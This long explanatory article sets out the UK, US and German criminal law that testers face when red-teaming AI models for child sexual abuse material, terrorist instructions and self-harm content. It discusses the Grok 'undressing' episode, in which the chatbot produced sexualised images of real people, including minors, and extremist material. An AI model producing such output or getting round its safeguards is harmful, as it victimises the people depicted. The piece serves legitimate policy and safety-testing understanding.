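# Legal and ethical rules for testing AI systems for illegal content

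## Why testing for illegal content can itself be illegal

Red-teaming means testing an AI system by acting as a hostile or careless user would, to find its failures. The term comes from the military, where red teams tried to infiltrate their own side's front lines. It was later adopted in computer security, where red teams break into their own organisation's systems before a criminal does. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), red-teaming generative AI increasingly means deliberately provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses. This provoking is called elicitation, which means trying to get a model to produce a given kind of output.

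Getting an AI system to produce harmful output in a test usually does no damage. A tester who coaxes a chatbot into giving bad medical advice ends up with a screenshot and a bug report. But some outputs are illegal in themselves. If a tester asks an image generator for a sexual picture of a child and the safeguards fail, the tester has found a flaw, but has also caused a new illegal picture to be made and now has it on their computer. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer and policy fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, explained that the prompt is technically a request for the production of child pornography (the term US statutes still use), and that whoever receives the result then possesses it.

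### What the law forbids, and at what point

The problem arises mainly with three kinds of content. The first is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which some countries define broadly enough to include fully synthetic images. The second is terrorist content, such as propaganda for banned groups or instructions for an attack. The third is encouragement to suicide or self-harm, which a chatbot can produce as ordinary text.

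The law may punish making, possessing or sharing each of these three kinds of content, but which acts are crimes varies a good deal between them. British and American law criminalise all three acts for CSAM. For terrorist material, it depends on the document. In the UK, a person can commit an offence merely by possessing certain attack instructions, while the propaganda offences mostly concern spreading the material. The offences of encouraging suicide or serious self-harm concern what one person does towards another, so a reply that only the tester reads is ordinarily not a crime.

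Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, argue for treating CSAM more strictly because it does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. A tester can therefore remove most of the legal risk of a self-harm test by keeping the results private, but a tester who keeps a CSAM image private has still made and possessed it, and sending it to the developer as proof of the flaw would also be distributing it.

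### Four things people mean by "allowed"

A tester is legally safest when the act is not an offence. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that, around 2000, the US Supreme Court ruled that the constitution protects fully virtual sexual imagery of children if it is not obscene. A person who makes such an image therefore needs no defence under the child pornography statutes.

A defence gives weaker protection. A person with a defence did the forbidden act but is not guilty, usually on a ground they must raise or prove, and they may be arrested and tried before the defence helps them. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets UK ministers create a defence for authorised testers.

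A non-prosecution policy states that prosecutors will not charge certain conduct, but it leaves the offence in place. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) recounts that the US Department of Justice adopted one in 2022 for good-faith security research that could otherwise be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. The department can withdraw the policy.

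A company can promise by contract not to sue or ban people who test its product within stated limits. Many software companies make this promise to security researchers. In a March 2024 open letter, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates complained that research on AI safety had no comparable protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. A company can give up only its own rights, so its promise does not bind a prosecutor. A test that breaks no criminal law can still breach the terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that some researchers fear account suspension or legal reprisal for good-faith work.

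### Who does the testing

Developers test their own models, and some hire contractors, often in developing countries according to Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*. Those contractors are subject to the criminal law of the place where they work as well as to their client's instructions. Academics test from outside, as do charities such as Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. Regulators have also started testing. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, announced in its *Transparency notice* that its researchers would examine the chatbot Grok in February and March 2026 from accounts and devices that Ofcom manages. Journalists and campaign groups also test models, or count what other people's prompts have already produced.

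The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, is one of the few organisations in the world that may actively search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to *Illegal child abuse material generated by X's artificial intelligence Grok* (Carroll, 2026). In the United States, Mithani reports, the federal government has authorised only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) to handle it. Thorn's engineers therefore send work to authorised partners and wait for feedback. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that it would do more red-teaming itself if it could, "but we don't, because there's so much uncertainty" about which parts are legally risky.

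### The problem as developers describe it

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that because CSAM is illegal to possess or create in the United States, it is illegal to red-team AI models with it, "even simulated". OpenAI accepted that the prohibitions protect children, but said they make it harder to test and validate safeguards against such material. It backed a New York bill that would legally protect responsible work on detecting and reducing CSAM.

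This summary of American law is slightly too broad, given the Supreme Court's ruling on virtual imagery, but the exception is of little practical use to a tester. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that she had seen the Justice Department bring at least half a dozen obscenity cases over fully virtual AI images. The appeal courts that have considered images of a real, identifiable child have mostly denied them constitutional protection. A tester can't be sure which sort of image a prompt will produce, so it is reasonable for a company lawyer to advise against trying.

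The best evidence that such advice changes what companies do is a Stanford study that Pfefferkorn and colleagues published in July 2025. They interviewed 52 people, analysed documents from four public school districts and coded state legislation (Stanford Cyber Policy Center, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). The interviews ran from mid-2024 to early 2025 (Stanford HAI, *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Most of the study concerns schools and "nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, but one of its main findings is that legal risk hinders CSAM red-teaming at mainstream companies that build AI models. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix about individual employees "who don't want to go to prison for doing their jobs" and employers who fear both prosecution and bad publicity.

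Only some of the 52 interviewees could describe red-teaming from the inside, since they included educators, police, legislators and victims as well as platform staff. The finding is also evidence that people fear prosecution, not that testers have been charged. This fear has not stopped all such work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mithani that in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-model company Runway, promises thorough testing "to the extent legally permissible". Outsiders can't tell from such phrases how far the testing goes, and Mithani found that few companies discuss it publicly at all. Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, leaves the same gap. It recommends that tests reflect how offenders really misuse systems while staying within the law,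 even though offenders themselves do not.

A developer that does not test also faces legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) argues that providing a generative model can expose developers, researchers and company representatives to criminal liability for the CSAM that users make with it. In the United States, Section 230 shields online platforms from much liability for what users post, but it does not cover federal crimes.

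### The Grok episode

In the last days of 2025, Grok, a chatbot with weak image safeguards, began producing sexualised images at scale on the social network X. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X, where users can address it in public posts. A new feature let them edit photographs of real people with a short text instruction, including by undressing them. Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the launch to 29 December, although one of the best-known images, which showed two girls aged perhaps 12 to 16 in sexualised attire, is from the day before. The Grok account later posted an apology for that image. Many people quoted the apology as if xAI had written it, but the chatbot generated it in response to a user's prompt.

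The episode came to light quickly because the requests and many of the results were public. Reuters journalists watched X for ten minutes and counted 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and 20,000 images it had generated between 25 December and 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, according to age estimates from Google's Gemini model. The study also found Nazi and Islamic State material, as AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports.

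Estimates of the total followed within weeks. The New York Times (2026) estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women and children. Its widely repeated figure of about 23,000 images of children is less certain than it looks. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH found 101 such images in a sample of 20,000 and applied that rate to the 4.6 million images Grok had made. Even if the sample was perfectly random, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

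A bigger difficulty is whether those 23,000 images were legally CSAM. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls them CSAM, but CCDH counted sexualised images that probably showed children, which is a looser test than any criminal statute. For days, the IWF received reports of Grok images that it judged to fall below the legal threshold. Its analysts then found topless and sexualised images of girls aged between 11 and 13 on a dark web forum, where users boasted of having made them with Grok. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) states that those images would be CSAM under UK law. Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk's Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) adds that the IWF had found nothing so clearly illegal from the chatbot on X.

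Researchers who only collected public posts did not prompt Grok, so they avoided making illegal images themselves. They could still have possessed some, because anyone who downloads 20,000 unsorted images holds whatever is among them. A warning from an X spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, made no exception for people who wanted to test the feature directly. It said that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

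X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added technical restrictions on 14 January. Several countries banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a later Reuters report that prompts could still yield sexualised images even when the user said the person shown had not consented. Pfefferkorn used the scandal to press Congress for a legal safe harbour for testers. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission opened its own that month. Neither had reached a decision by early December, but Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

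A tester could have lawfully discovered that Grok would undress adults by using a photograph of a consenting colleague, so it would be wrong to blame the episode on legal limits on testing. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and notes that none of X's three annual risk reports under EU law assessed Grok. The law does hinder testing of what the model would do with images of children, and the authorities were no better placed than anyone else to find out. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, raised the question of what Grok had actually done with nudification before MPs in October 2026. "Until we got into the investigation, we did not know," he said, in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026); "it just appeared."

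## Deciding whether an output would be illegal: sexual content involving children

Whether a sexual image of a child is illegal can depend on how realistic it looks, whether the child exists, what the image shows and where the tester is. In England and Wales, an image of an invented child can be illegal, just as an image of a real child is, and the degree of realism determines which offence applies. In the United States, an image can be lawful because it shows no real child. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the two systems and finds that American law is narrower, especially in how it covers the models that make such images and instructions for making them.

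### Whether the image looks like a photograph

Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence in England and Wales to take, make or share an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child, meaning anyone under 18. A pseudo-photograph is an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) says an AI-generated image will most likely meet that definition. If the image gives the impression that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child, even if the prompt asked for an adult.

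The Act does not define "indecent", and juries decide whether an image is indecent by ordinary standards of propriety. The threshold is low, and Mai and colleagues note that it covers erotic poses as well as sexual acts. This is why the Internet Watch Foundation could treat Grok-generated topless images of girls as criminal under UK law.

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which covers "prohibited images" of children, applies to images that nobody would mistake for a photograph. These include cartoons, illustrations, animations and unrealistic AI images, and the child can be imaginary. The threshold is higher than for photographs. The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on the child's genitals or anal region or show one of the sexual acts listed in the section. A suggestive drawing of a clothed child would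 probably not meet this threshold, but a photo-realistic version of the same pose might be indecent.

Realism also matters in American federal law, but for a different reason. The federal definition of child pornography includes a computer-generated image that is "indistinguishable from" one of a real minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) explains that an image meets this test if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The definition of "indistinguishable" excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. "Sexually explicit conduct" is also narrower than English indecency. It requires a sexual act or a lascivious display of the genitals or pubic area, so a topless picture would not ordinarily qualify.

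A tester in England who uses adult pornography as a substitute has other offences to check. IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 it became a crime in England and Wales to possess or share certain pornographic images depicting strangulation, suffocation, simulated incest or sexualised minors.

### Whether the child is real

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects pictures as well as words, so Congress can ban sexual images of children only under exceptions that the Supreme Court has recognised.

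Obscenity is the older exception. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if, taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that this requires judging context, which nobody can do from an image alone. A tester therefore can't rely on an automatic classifier to determine whether an output is obscene.

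In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court recognised a separate exception for sexual images made with real children, whether obscene or not. The Court reasoned that making the images abuses a child, that circulating them prolongs the harm, and that selling them gives people a motive to make more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it allowed states to punish people for possessing such images even at home.

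Congress tried in 1996 to extend the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor. The Supreme Court struck that language down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because virtual images record no crime and producing them creates no victim. The government had argued that abusers would use virtual images to groom children, or that the images would encourage them to offend. The Court answered that the state cannot ban speech merely because it might lead to a crime later. The government also argued that virtual images sustain the market for real ones, which the Court found implausible because few people would risk prosecution for abusing children if computer images would sell as well. Finally, the government argued that defendants would pass off real images as fake. The Court replied that the state may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

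Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" in the definition that section 2252A of the federal criminal code uses, and created a separate child obscenity offence in section 1466A. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see how the new definition differs meaningfully from the one the Court had rejected. When she wrote in February 2024, no court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. Section 2252A also lets a defendant avoid conviction by proving that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. This defence does not cover altered images of an identifiable child.

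Section 1466A is more legally secure because obscenity law has never depended on harm to a real child. The section covers drawings and cartoons as well as realistic images, even if the child depicted does not exist. Prosecutors have seldom used it. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn searched a legal database and found 7,475 cases citing section 2252A but only 138 citing section 1466A. She suggests that prosecutors may avoid it because they must satisfy the Miller test for obscenity, whereas photographic CSAM is almost automatically illegal.

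Prosecutors can still win such cases over cartoons. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a 2025 appeal, a federal court upheld a man's conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. The court rejected his argument that the law was unconstitutional when applied to images of children who do not exist, holding that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images, whether the children are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case and described the image as a hand-drawn cartoon that shows no real or real-looking person.

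An output may show a real child even if the prompt named nobody. Federal law also covers images altered to show an identifiable real child in a sexual act, and the Supreme Court's 2002 ruling left that ban in place. Deciding who is identifiable can be hard. Mai and colleagues describe research that matched faces from synthetic collections to real faces in the training data, although human reviewers found some of the matches wrong. Existing guidance does not specify how close a resemblance has to be.

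Pfefferkorn identifies training data as another possible link to real victims. In her view, Congress can also criminalise a computer-generated image if the model's training data included actual abuse imagery. An outside tester usually cannot check what a model was trained on, so an image that looks like protected speech could be unprotected because of training data the tester has never seen.

### Whether the output is text

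If a chatbot writes a sexual story about a child, the offences in England and Wales covering indecent photographs and prohibited images do not apply to the text, but someone who publishes it could still be prosecuted under the Obscene Publications Act 1959. In the United States, sections 2252A and 1466A apply only to visual depictions, but general obscenity laws can apply to words. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a federal appeal court upheld convictions for text-only emails as well as for anime cartoons. Canada's Criminal Code goes further by including some purely written descriptions of sexual activity with a person under 18 in its definition of child sexual abuse material.

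Section 69 of the UK's Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually, which the government calls a "paedophile manual". If a tester asks a chatbot for such advice and saves the answer, the saved file could count as a paedophile manual. Mai and colleagues say American federal law has no equivalent offence.

As Parliament first wrote it, section 69 did not cover guidance on making pseudo-photographs or prohibited images, so it missed most guides to making abuse images with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation found one such guide circulating on dark web forums in March 2023. Section 75 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the offence to advice about creating these images. A red-team report that explains step by step how to get illegal images out of a model could then fall within the offence, even if it contains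 no image. Section 75 was not in force on 25 August 2026, although Mai and colleagues, writing in November, describe the offence as already covering AI images. A tester should check whether section 75 is in force before keeping such notes.

Mai and colleagues report that official guidance in both countries treats data that someone can convert into an image as equivalent to the image, so changing an image's file format does not turn it into text. A tester who compresses an illegal picture into a zip file still possesses it. It is unclear whether a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, could count as convertible data. Unlike a zip file that corresponds to one particular image, a model can produce a vast range of images, most of them lawful.

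### Making, receiving and possessing

English law punishes making an indecent image of a child more severely than possessing one. Since about 2000, the courts have held that someone who deliberately downloads or opens such an image, knowing what it is likely to be, makes it. A tester who generates a realistic image could therefore face the more serious charge, and so could a colleague who opens the file to check it.

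| Law | What it covers | Acts it punishes | Longest prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1 | Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs | Taking, making, sharing, or possessing with a view to sharing | 10 years |
| Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160 | Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs | Possessing | 5 years |
| Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 | Prohibited images | Possessing | 3 years |
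| Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 | Advice on abusing children sexually | Possessing | 3 years |

Under US federal law, a person convicted of receiving or distributing child pornography under section 2252A faces five to 20 years in prison. Possession alone carries no minimum sentence for a first offender. Section 1466A uses the same penalties and treats production as seriously as receipt or distribution. A tester who gets an image from a company's server could be treated as having received, produced and possessed it.

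Section 2252A(d) gives a narrow defence to a charge of possession. The defendant must have had fewer than three images and acted promptly and in good faith either to destroy each one or to report the matter to the police and give them access. They must not have kept the images or let anyone else see them. Section 1466A contains a similar defence. Someone who finds a single image by accident might qualify, but a tester who deliberately runs hundreds of prompts could exceed the limit within minutes. The defence does not apply to production, receipt or distribution.

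*United States v. Anderegg* has tested how far the Constitution protects a person who makes such images privately. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer from Wisconsin, used an image model on his own laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of invented children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and also with transferring them to a child under 16. In the Justice Department's 2024 announcement of the case, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that AI-generated CSAM still counts as CSAM.

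The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the others. On 25 August 2026, three judges of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, unanimously agreed with him. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reproduces their opinion. The judges relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that the state cannot punish a person merely for possessing obscene material at home. They rejected the government's argument that *Stanley* covered only images of adults, because that ruling was based on the privacy of the home and not on what the films showed.

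The government also argued that AI images are a danger to real children, which would have let the court treat them like photographs of abuse. It had conceded that Anderegg's images did not show an actual child and could not be linked to one. The judges found that the Supreme Court had already rejected each of the government's arguments in *Free Speech Coalition*. That decision left room for evidence of a stronger connection between virtual images and abuse, but the judges thought the government had repeated its case from more than 20 years earlier.

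The judges were uneasy about the result. Judge Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a separate one asking the Supreme Court for guidance, and Judge Kolar joined it. Lee noted that in 2002 Justice Thomas had foreseen a time when prosecutors could no longer prove that an image showed a real child, and had suggested that the government might then have good reason to ban some virtual images. The legal commentary *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court.

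*Anderegg* offers testers very little protection. It concerns possession at home, so it doesn't protect a company that stores test results on an office computer. The production charge against Anderegg also still stands, and a tester who prompts a model for such an image is arguably producing one.

### Possessing or building the software

A tester may break the law without generating anything. Section 72 of the 2026 Act inserts a software offence into the Sexual Offences Act 2003 as section 46A. In England and Wales, it is now an offence to make or adapt a thing for use in creating child sexual abuse images (a "CSA image-generator"), or to possess, supply or offer to supply one. The offence covers software for making prohibited images as well as realistic ones, and the maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived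 in it is guilty too.

The offence is unlikely to apply to most AI developers. The government factsheet states that it "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse images. Mai and colleagues also read it as covering software made with that intention, not every model capable of making such images. However, they note that researchers have no agreed way to tell whether a model is specialised for abuse.

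Testers have more reason for caution, because a researcher who downloads an offender's modified model to study it would possess an image-generator. The same might be true of a researcher who retrains an ordinary model to find out how easily it learns to produce abuse images, since the offence covers adapting a thing for that use. "Thing" includes information in electronic form, so it could arguably cover a saved collection of prompts written to produce illegal images.

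The section contains several defences, and the defendant must prove the one they rely on. One protects a person who received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another protects a person who did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Others protect people who acted for Ofcom's online safety functions, for the intelligence agencies, or to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A charity's tester might argue that testing prevents crime, but the section does not mention research. The factsheet instead refers to the technology testing defence, which could cover possession of these generators.

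The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but section 72 takes effect only when ministers make regulations, as section 255 provides. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the first regulations brought only some of the Act into force on 29 June. The official text of 25 August still marked section 72 as not in force. In May the factsheet described these modified models as not yet illegal in the UK.

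American federal law has no equivalent offence, but some states do. Mai and colleagues compare three:

- Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. A general-purpose model has other purposes, so it would fall outside the ban.
- Tennessee makes it a crime knowingly to possess, distribute or produce a tool designed for creating CSAM. A researcher who merely keeps a copy could break this law.
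- Minnesota prohibits the owner of a website or app from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, adult or child. The owner's intentions do not matter. The ban exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

A red-teamer studying a specialised abuse model would therefore face the clearest legal risk in Tennessee, while Minnesota's law is more likely to affect the company whose image editor fails the test.

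### Which country's law applies

Several countries' laws may apply to the same test. For example, a tester in London could prompt a model on a server in California, then send the results to a developer in Munich. English law also applies to what some people do abroad. Once section 72 is in force, a company incorporated in the UK could commit the image-generator offence through its conduct in another country.

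German law has an especially wide reach. For *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, two public prosecutors from Bavaria and two legal scholars separately analysed hypothetical cases and then resolved their differences. They concluded that an offence takes place in Germany if the user or the person responsible for the model acts there, even when the server is elsewhere. German authorities may even prosecute CSAM offences that took place abroad and involved no Germans. No German court has yet confirmed how this reading of the statutes applies to AI developers.

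In the basic case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately generates realistic CSAM. The user commits the main offence. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted intentionally, which can include knowingly accepting the risk. German criminal law punishes individuals, not companies, so prosecutors could not charge the company. If someone else has modified the model, liability shifts mainly to the last person who modified it.

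A provider is unlikely to be convicted of aiding and abetting if it used state-of-the-art safeguards that reduced the risk of misuse to a tolerable level. Weak or missing safeguards suggest that the provider accepted the risk. Banning CSAM in the terms of use gives no protection and may count against the provider, because it proves that the provider foresaw the misuse. Technical expertise can also count against the provider, since an expert can hardly claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model.

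The safeguards must also be up to date whenever someone downloads the model or, if it is hosted, at every request. The prosecutors and scholars therefore recommend hosting models where possible and updating the safeguards regularly.

They also recommend red-teaming, which creates legal risks for a German developer. Testing helps to show that the safeguards are good enough, but anyone who deliberately generates realistic CSAM commits the main offence in their analysis. If a test reveals a problem and the developer does nothing, a prosecutor could also use the test report as evidence that the developer knew of the risk and accepted it.

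### A cartoon of an invented child

Suppose a tester is checking whether an image generator's filters work on cartoons. The filters fail, and the tool returns a drawing of an invented child in a sexual act, which is now saved on the tester's work laptop.

In England, the Protection of Children Act does not apply because the drawing does not look like a photograph. Section 62 of the 2009 Act probably does, because the drawing shows a sexual act and a court would very likely find it pornographic and obscene. It makes no difference that the child is imaginary. The tester possesses a prohibited image and would need a defence, such as a legitimate reason for having it. If the tester emails the file to the developer, the developer's staff will also possess it. If the tool had instead drawn the child clothed and in a suggestive pose, the drawing might fall outside section 62. The general-purpose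 tool itself would not be an image-generator under the 2026 Act, since nobody made or adapted it for abuse images.

In the United States, section 2252A does not apply, because the drawing shows no identifiable child and nobody could mistake it for a real one. The tester's liability depends on whether the drawing is obscene under section 1466A. If it is not, the First Amendment protects it and the tester has committed no federal offence. If it is, the tester may have produced and received obscene material, and emailing it to the developer could add distribution. *Anderegg* would not protect the tester, because the ruling covers only possession at home and the laptop is at work. The tester might argue that the picture has scientific value as a test result, but the Miller test concerns the value of the work itself, and a jury could well decide that a pornographic cartoon has none.

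Under German law, the same tester would probably not have committed an offence. According to the prosecutors and scholars, generating a non-realistic image is not a crime if the user does not intend to disseminate it. They define dissemination as making the image public or giving it to someone who will. A confidential report to the developer would seem not to count as dissemination, but putting the picture in a published paper would.

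## Deciding whether an output would be illegal: terrorist and self-harm content

A sexual image of a child is often illegal regardless of its maker's intent. Most laws on terrorist material and self-harm content instead punish people for what they intended to do with the material, or for sharing it. A tester who asks a chatbot for Islamic State propaganda, reads the answer and shows it to nobody has usually committed no offence. The main exception is the UK's ban on possessing attack instructions, under which a tester who has them needs a defence.

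### Attack instructions in the UK

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such information online and raised the maximum prison term from 10 years to 15.

Section 58 covers only information that is practically useful. In *K v Regina* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that a document that only encourages terrorism falls outside the section. A 2010 judgment published by The National Archives adds that the information must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person". A chatbot's poem praising a bomber therefore falls outside the section, and a general explanation of why some chemicals are unstable probably does too. The section does cover advice on how to drive a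 vehicle into a crowd on a bridge. It may not cover garbled instructions that could never work, but few testers know enough to identify them.

The leading case is *Regina v G; Regina v J* (2009), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. G, a prisoner with paranoid schizophrenia, had collected diagrams and drawn up plans to bomb an army centre. He said he had done it to upset the prison officers. Police had arrested J, Pa Monde Jobe, with files that included an al-Qaeda training manual. The Lords held that prosecutors must prove that the defendant had control of a record likely to give a terrorist practical help, knew he had it, and knew what kind of information it contained. They do not have to prove a terrorist purpose.

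A tester who asks for attack instructions and saves the answer meets all three conditions. Test software usually logs every output automatically, so the record exists before anyone reads it, and the person who wrote the prompts can hardly deny knowing what kind of material it contains. Jonathan Hall, the barrister who was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, suggested that chatbots might reduce prosecutions under section 58 because people planning attacks would no longer need to keep a manual, but testers do keep the outputs.

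Defendants can rely on the defence of reasonable excuse. They only have to produce enough evidence to raise it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In *K*, the Court of Appeal had treated any purpose other than helping terrorism as a reasonable excuse. The Lords rejected this, pointing out that it would excuse a burglar who held details of the Home Secretary's security system because he planned to steal her jewellery. They left the question to the jury, which may consider the defendant's background and associates, how he got the material and how long he kept it.

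The European Court of Human Rights' *Jobe v. the United Kingdom* (2011) shows how that uncertainty can affect a defendant. Jobe said he had found most of the files while researching military training in Gambia, whose army he was thinking of joining. He pleaded guilty in February 2008, withdrew the plea after *K* widened the defence, and pleaded guilty again after the House of Lords narrowed it. He could not tell whether a jury would accept his excuse, and he had already spent so long in custody that a guilty plea meant almost immediate release. The European Court rejected his complaint that the offence was too vague, reasoning that any new offence is somewhat uncertain until the courts have interpreted it.

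In 2019 Parliament amended the law so that a reasonable excuse expressly includes "carrying out work as a journalist" and "academic research", as well as cases where the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information. A university researcher therefore no longer depends on a jury finding the purpose reasonable, although prosecutors can still dispute that research was the real purpose. The list is not exhaustive, so a red-teamer at a company or charity can argue that safety testing is an equally good excuse. The argument is strong, but a jury would have to accept it.

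Prosecutors also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, the head of the Crown Prosecution Service, to bring a case in England and Wales. The Lords saw this as a sign that Parliament did not want every breach prosecuted. The requirement does not stop the police from making arrests.

### The arrest of Rizwaan Sabir

In May 2008, police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a master's student at the University of Nottingham, on suspicion of possessing extremist material. He was studying terrorism for his dissertation and preparing for a PhD on radical Islamic groups, according to Times Higher Education's *Research into Islamic terrorism led to police response* (2008). The material was an edited version of the al-Qaeda training manual, which anyone could find online. Police also arrested a clerical worker at the university to whom Sabir had sent it.

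Sabir expected to be out in a couple of hours. The police held both men for six days before releasing them without charge, as Newman (2008) reported in *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law*.

Sabir had a good excuse, but section 58 makes that a defence only for "a person charged with an offence". Police can arrest someone on reasonable suspicion long before any charge, and at the time they could hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days without charge (the limit is now 14). The 2019 wording would have made Sabir's defence much stronger at trial and might have made the police hesitate, but they would still have had the power to arrest him.

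Nottinghamshire Police paid him £20,000 in September 2011. "That cloud of suspicion has been hanging over me for three years," he told Channel 4 News (Soni, *Student compensated after terror arrest*, 2011). Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, records that the police never apologised for the arrest. They did apologise for an unlawful stop and search in 2010, and agreed to correct or delete false intelligence, including an entry that he had a terrorism conviction.

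The police also mishandled a witness who could have explained the research. In *British police fabricate terrorist case against Rizwaan Sabir*, Whelan (2012) reported that Rod Thornton, formerly a terrorism specialist at Nottingham, had complained that officers made up what he told them in an interview, and that an internal police inquiry had upheld his complaint. The article appeared on the World Socialist Web Site, a campaigning outlet hostile to the police, but the finding it reported came from the police themselves.

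A tester who plans to ask a model for attack instructions should therefore put the purpose in writing beforehand and lodge it with someone the police would believe. University rules for security-sensitive research exist partly for this reason. The tester should also consider who else will receive the output, because a colleague who opens the file possesses it too and needs their own excuse.

### Propaganda, and what Hall found when he tried chatbots

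Two offences in the Terrorism Act 2006 cover most written propaganda. Section 1 punishes publishing a statement that members of the public are likely to understand as encouraging terrorism. Encouragement can be indirect, such as glorifying an attack in a way that suggests people should copy it. Section 2 punishes distributing a publication that encourages terrorism or would be useful to terrorists, or possessing one with a view to distributing it. Both offences require the defendant to intend the harmful effect or be reckless about it, and both carry up to 15 years in prison.

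The Terrorism Act 2000 contains further offences about banned organisations. Section 12 makes it an offence to invite support for one, or to express a supportive opinion while reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. Section 13 makes it an offence to display or publish an image, such as a flag, in circumstances that arouse reasonable suspicion that the person is a member or supporter of a banned organisation.

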